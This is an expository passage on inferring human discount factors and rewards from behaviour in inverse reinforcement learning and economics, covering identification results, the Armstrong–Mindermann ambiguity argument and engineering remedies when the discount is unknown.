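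Abbring and Daljord illustrate the gap with a model in which someone measures the sum of two unknowns three times. This gives three equations in two unknowns, and the theorem applies, but no number of such measurements would reveal either unknown.

This criticism removes a reason for trusting the estimates but does not show that they are wrong. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, even think the mammography model may be identified. They prove that two suitable exclusion restrictions narrow b and δ to a finite number of pairs, but their method requires people to be sophisticated and doesn't readily extend to naive ones.

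Abbring and colleagues also found that b and δ are hard to estimate separately even when they are identified. How people respond to something one step ahead depends mainly on the product bδ. For example, b = 0.7 with δ = 0.95 gives a weight of 0.665 after one step, and so does b = 0.75 with δ = 0.887. After two steps the weights are 0.63 and 0.59. For a reward of 1, that difference changes the probability of a choice by about one percentage point. A reward ten steps away would distinguish the two pairs much better, with weights of 0.42 and 0.23, but field data seldom contain changes with such clear timing. Abbring and colleagues found this imprecision in simulations of a three-period problem. They report it in margarine purchases too, but the posted paper omits those estimates because the surviving authors could no longer access the data.

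One suggested alternative is to look for preference reversals, which define present bias. Someone who pays to lock away their savings gives up options and gets nothing for it today, which an exponential discounter has no reason to do. Abbring and colleagues knew of no dynamic discrete choice study that had formally used such commitments to identify discounting. Commitments would also reveal only people who foresee their own reversals. Naive people see no need to commit, and Fang and Wang's results suggest that some of the people who most need an accurate model are naive.

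### Watching people in more than one environment

An observer who can change the environment can create an exclusion restriction instead of waiting for a natural one. In the earlier choice between 1 now and 4 after three steps, a person with γ = 0.5 took the 1 about 62% of the time. If the observer doesn't know the later reward, x, this choice rate shows only that xγ³ = 0.5, which is true for any γ above 0 with a suitable x. If the observer also offers the same reward after one step and the person waits 73% of the time, then xγ = 2. Dividing the first equation by the second gives γ² = 0.25, so γ is 0.5 and x is 4. The observer still needs to know β and the value of the immediate reward, and has to assume that the later reward is worth the same whenever it arrives.

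A third delay can test whether a single γ is right. If the person really discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, the later reward is worth 2 after one step and 1 after three. An observer who assumes exponential discounting would infer a γ of 0.71 and a reward of 2.83 instead of 4. With a delay of two steps, this observer would expect the person to choose the reward of 1 about 39.8% of the time, while the true figure is 41.7%. Detecting the difference would take roughly 2,500 choices at that delay, even if the observer knew the percentages at the other two delays exactly.

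Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general result of this kind in 2021. According to Rawat and Rust, the result shows that an observer who sees the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different transitions can identify the reward up to a constant. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland and colleagues consider a related case where two experts share an environment and a reward but have different discount factors, both known to the observer.

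The condition for success in that case follows from the earlier formula for all the rewards that fit one person's behaviour. However we assign numbers to the states, as long as the numbers aren't all equal, there must be some state in which the choice of action affects the expected number of the next state. If this holds, the two experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. It fails, for example, if the state includes the weather and the experts can't affect it. We then can't learn from their behaviour how much they like sunshine, but this does no harm unless the reward is used in a machine that can influence the weather.

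These results take the discount γ as given. The person's behaviour also determines γ only if no single reward can explain that behaviour in every environment at a wrong value of γ. The behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant if all the rewards that explain it in every environment at the true γ differ only by a constant. The observer must also know the transitions and how random the person's choices are, and the person must have the same reward and discount in every environment.

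Rawat and Rust cite Yao and colleagues' *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) as showing that rewards and discount factors can both be identified from the behaviour of experts with different horizons. According to its own summary, which claims less, the paper assumes that all the experts share one reward, describes the set of rewards and discount factors that could explain their behaviour, and tests in several domains how well the learned reward carries over. It also shows that simple extensions of a standard IRL algorithm allow degenerate solutions, such as one that gives several experts the same discount factor.

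Suppose one expert always takes a reward of 1 now and another always waits three steps for a reward of x. In truth x is 4, and their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9. An algorithm that assumes both experts are optimal could instead assign both a discount factor of 0.9 and set x to about 1.37. The two options would then have equal value, so both experts' choices would be optimal despite their different behaviour.

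Experts who make Boltzmann-style errors reveal more about their rewards and discount factors, but not always enough to determine them. With ten states and two actions, two experts in the same environment provide 20 free probabilities. There are 21 unknowns, made up of two discount factors and 19 reward differences, so the behaviour can't determine all of them in general. With three actions there are 40 probabilities and 31 unknowns, so a unique solution is possible, but counting equations does not prove that one exists, as the dispute over the mammography proof showed.

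The assumption that reward and discount stay constant may be the hardest to defend with real people. Moving someone from a laboratory to a shop changes the transitions, but it can also change what they want and how patiently they choose, so it is safer to vary only the delay within one setting.

### Learning the discount from data

A machine-learning system can fit γ as another parameter. This gives a meaningful answer if the designer has restricted the reward, for example by assuming that a bus's running costs rise linearly with its mileage. Abbring and Daljord cite a proof by Komarova and colleagues that assumptions of this type can identify the discount factor without an exclusion restriction. But the estimate then depends on the assumption. If running costs rise faster at high mileages, the algorithm may adjust γ to compensate.

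The discount estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of the passing tastes or errors that make choices look random. Norets and Tang showed that an analyst who assumes almost nothing about this distribution can't rule out any discount factor between 0 and 1, even with a restricted form for the reward. The log-odds calculations in this section all rely on one specific distribution.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) derived an equation for the best policy in continuous time under any discount function and used a neural network to solve it approximately. They also developed a way to infer properties of the discount function from decisions, and tested the approach on two simulated problems. The tests are evidence that the computation is feasible, but not that the method would recover a real person's discounting, because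 a simulated decision-maker follows the assumed model by construction.

Researchers can also learn the whole link between rewards and behaviour instead of choosing a family of discount functions. Skalse and Abate credit Shah and colleagues (2019) with pioneering this approach. Shah and colleagues learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, and concluded that this posed significant practical challenges.

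Estimating the discount factor first and the rewards second makes sense if the first step uses tasks with a known reward. Suppose an observer knows that the later payment in the three-step example is worth 4 to the person. The 62% then implies that 4γ³ = 0.5, so γ is 0.5, and the observer can use this value to infer unknown rewards from other choices. However, the value may not carry over to those choices, because estimated discount factors vary so much with the kind of choice that someone may be patient about money but impatient about food.

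Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) question whether any fitting method could work without such outside knowledge. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they describe a person as a reward paired with a planner, which can be any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Many different pairs produce the same behaviour. Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here.

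The person who chooses 1 now over 4 later does so because γ is 0.5, but other pairs of reward and planner fit the same behaviour perfectly. We could say that they get a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and that their planner maximises immediate reward. We could also say that they want nothing, and that their planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward is. We could even reverse the sign of the true reward and give them a planner that seeks the worst outcome.

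These degenerate pairs are also never much more complex than the true pair, and may be simpler, if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any program that contains the true reward and planner can compute the person's behaviour, and a few more lines can turn that behaviour into a reward for doing exactly what the person does, or into a planner that ignores rewards.

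More data doesn't answer this argument, because a planner that ignores rewards can reproduce the person's behaviour however many environments it is observed in. Restricting the planner does help. Assuming that the person maximises a discounted sum of rewards rules out both the planner that ignores rewards and the one that seeks bad outcomes. It doesn't rule out a reward for doing whatever the person does, because maximising that reward with γ = 0 reproduces the behaviour, and program length gives little reason to reject it.

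A different idea of simplicity could rule it out. A preference for rewards with few non-zero entries would favour a single reward of 4 over a separate reward for each thing the person does. But this preference is an assumption about what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need such assumptions, which they call normative, and cannot get them from behaviour. Their argument therefore doesn't conflict with the economists' results. The claim that petrol is worth the same with two points as with nine also comes from outside the data on drivers' choices.

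### Acting without an estimate

Some remedies change the data so that the discount matters less. For example, raters can judge clips by regret, see the outcome first or be trained to judge in a particular way. An engineer who already has a fitted reward but doesn't know the human discount has other options.

The easiest remedy is to plan with the same discount that the learning method used for inference. When the objective is learned from demonstrations, this removes the error caused by using different discounts for inference and planning, and Xu and colleagues' simulations with deliberately short horizons give the remedy some experimental support. It does not remove the errors that a wrong discount causes when the environment changes, which those simulations did not test.

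Using the same discount for fitting and planning is a weaker remedy when the reward is learned from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues could have fitted their robotics rewards with the 0.995 discount they used for planning. But if their raters weighed all parts of a clip equally, the fitted reward for an event that always came 60 steps into a clip would then have been about 35% too high.

A second precaution is to publish the inference discount along with the reward, so that later users don't change the discount without realising that they are changing the objective. This doesn't correct an error by itself, but it can make one repairable. Suppose a user knows that the fitted reward of 0.686 came from a three-step delay with γ = 0.9. If they later learn that the person's γ was 0.5, they can work out that the choices implied a present value of 0.686 × 0.9³ = 0.5, and hence a reward of 0.5/0.5³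 = 4. For larger problems they would also need the transitions, the behavioural model and preferably the original data. How often publishing the discount would prevent mistakes in practice seems to be untested.

Restricting the class of possible rewards reduces the ambiguity directly, provided that the class contains the true reward, as Skalse and Abate require. Chan and colleagues' simulations with only 64 possible rewards gave this approach some support, and a test in a changed environment provides further evidence. Rawat and Rust describe an algorithm by Fu and colleagues (2018) that learns a reward and a shaping potential separately. If outcomes are certain and the reward depends only on the state, the algorithm recovers the true reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues used it to learn a reward for a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of the robot's legs. The learned reward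 allowed the robot to develop a new way of crawling, while a policy from a rival imitation method failed completely.

But this restriction doesn't remove the effect of a wrong discount. If we repeat the derivation with different human and inference discounts, the learned reward for a state becomes, up to a constant,

true reward + (human γ / inference γ − 1) × V

where V is the value of the state to the person. Suppose a state gives 1 on every step for ever, and the human discount is 0.95, so V is 20 if we ignore the entropy bonus. A state one step away gives nothing and has a V of 19. With an inference discount of 0.9, the algorithm adds about 5.6% of V to each reward. The good state then gets 2.11 and the state next to it gets 1.06, although its true reward is 0. This is the same kind of error that led an agent to stay halfway to its goal in Marklund and colleagues' example. The restriction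 has made the learned reward unique, but unique and wrong.

The remaining option is to choose a policy that performs acceptably across a range of possible discounts. The engineer has to refit the reward for each discount, because no planning discount can correct for a fitted reward of 0.686.

Suppose the engineer knows only that the person takes an immediate reward of 1 over a later reward three steps away 62% of the time, and thinks that the discount factor γ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The later reward could then be anything from 4 down to 0.686. The system has to choose for the person when the delay is only one step. If γ is 0.5, waiting is worth 2, so taking the 1 would lose 1. If γ is 0.9, waiting is worth 0.62, so waiting would lose 0.38. An engineer who wants to keep the largest possible loss small would make the system wait.

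The result depends on the range of γ. If the engineer instead believed that γ was between 0.6 and 0.99, taking the 1 could lose at most 0.39 and waiting could lose at most 0.49, so the same rule would make the system take the 1. The engineer must also restrict the class of rewards, because nearly any policy could look disastrous under some reward with enormous shaping terms. These losses also use the person's own discount, which is the wrong standard if the person regards their impatience as a weakness.

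An engineer who doesn't know the discount can average over the possible values instead of guarding against the worst one. Suppose the reward is known and the engineer considers every γ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average of γᵗ is then 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. A system that maximised this average afresh at every step, measuring t from the present each time, could therefore make a plan and later abandon it, as a naive hyperbolic discounter can.

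Sometimes the engineer doesn't need to choose between discounts. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that some predictions about changed environments are the same for every reward and discount that fit the data. Rolland and colleagues also found conditions on the training environments under which a learned reward transfers to new ones without being fully identified. An engineer can check for such agreement by refitting the reward at several discounts and comparing the resulting policies. If the policies all lead to the same action, the choice of discount within that range doesn't affect the decision. If they differ, the engineer knows where asking the user would be most informative. The check is easy to run in simulation, but there seems to be no published trial of it, or of planning over a range of discounts, with real people whose rewards and discounts were both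 unknown.
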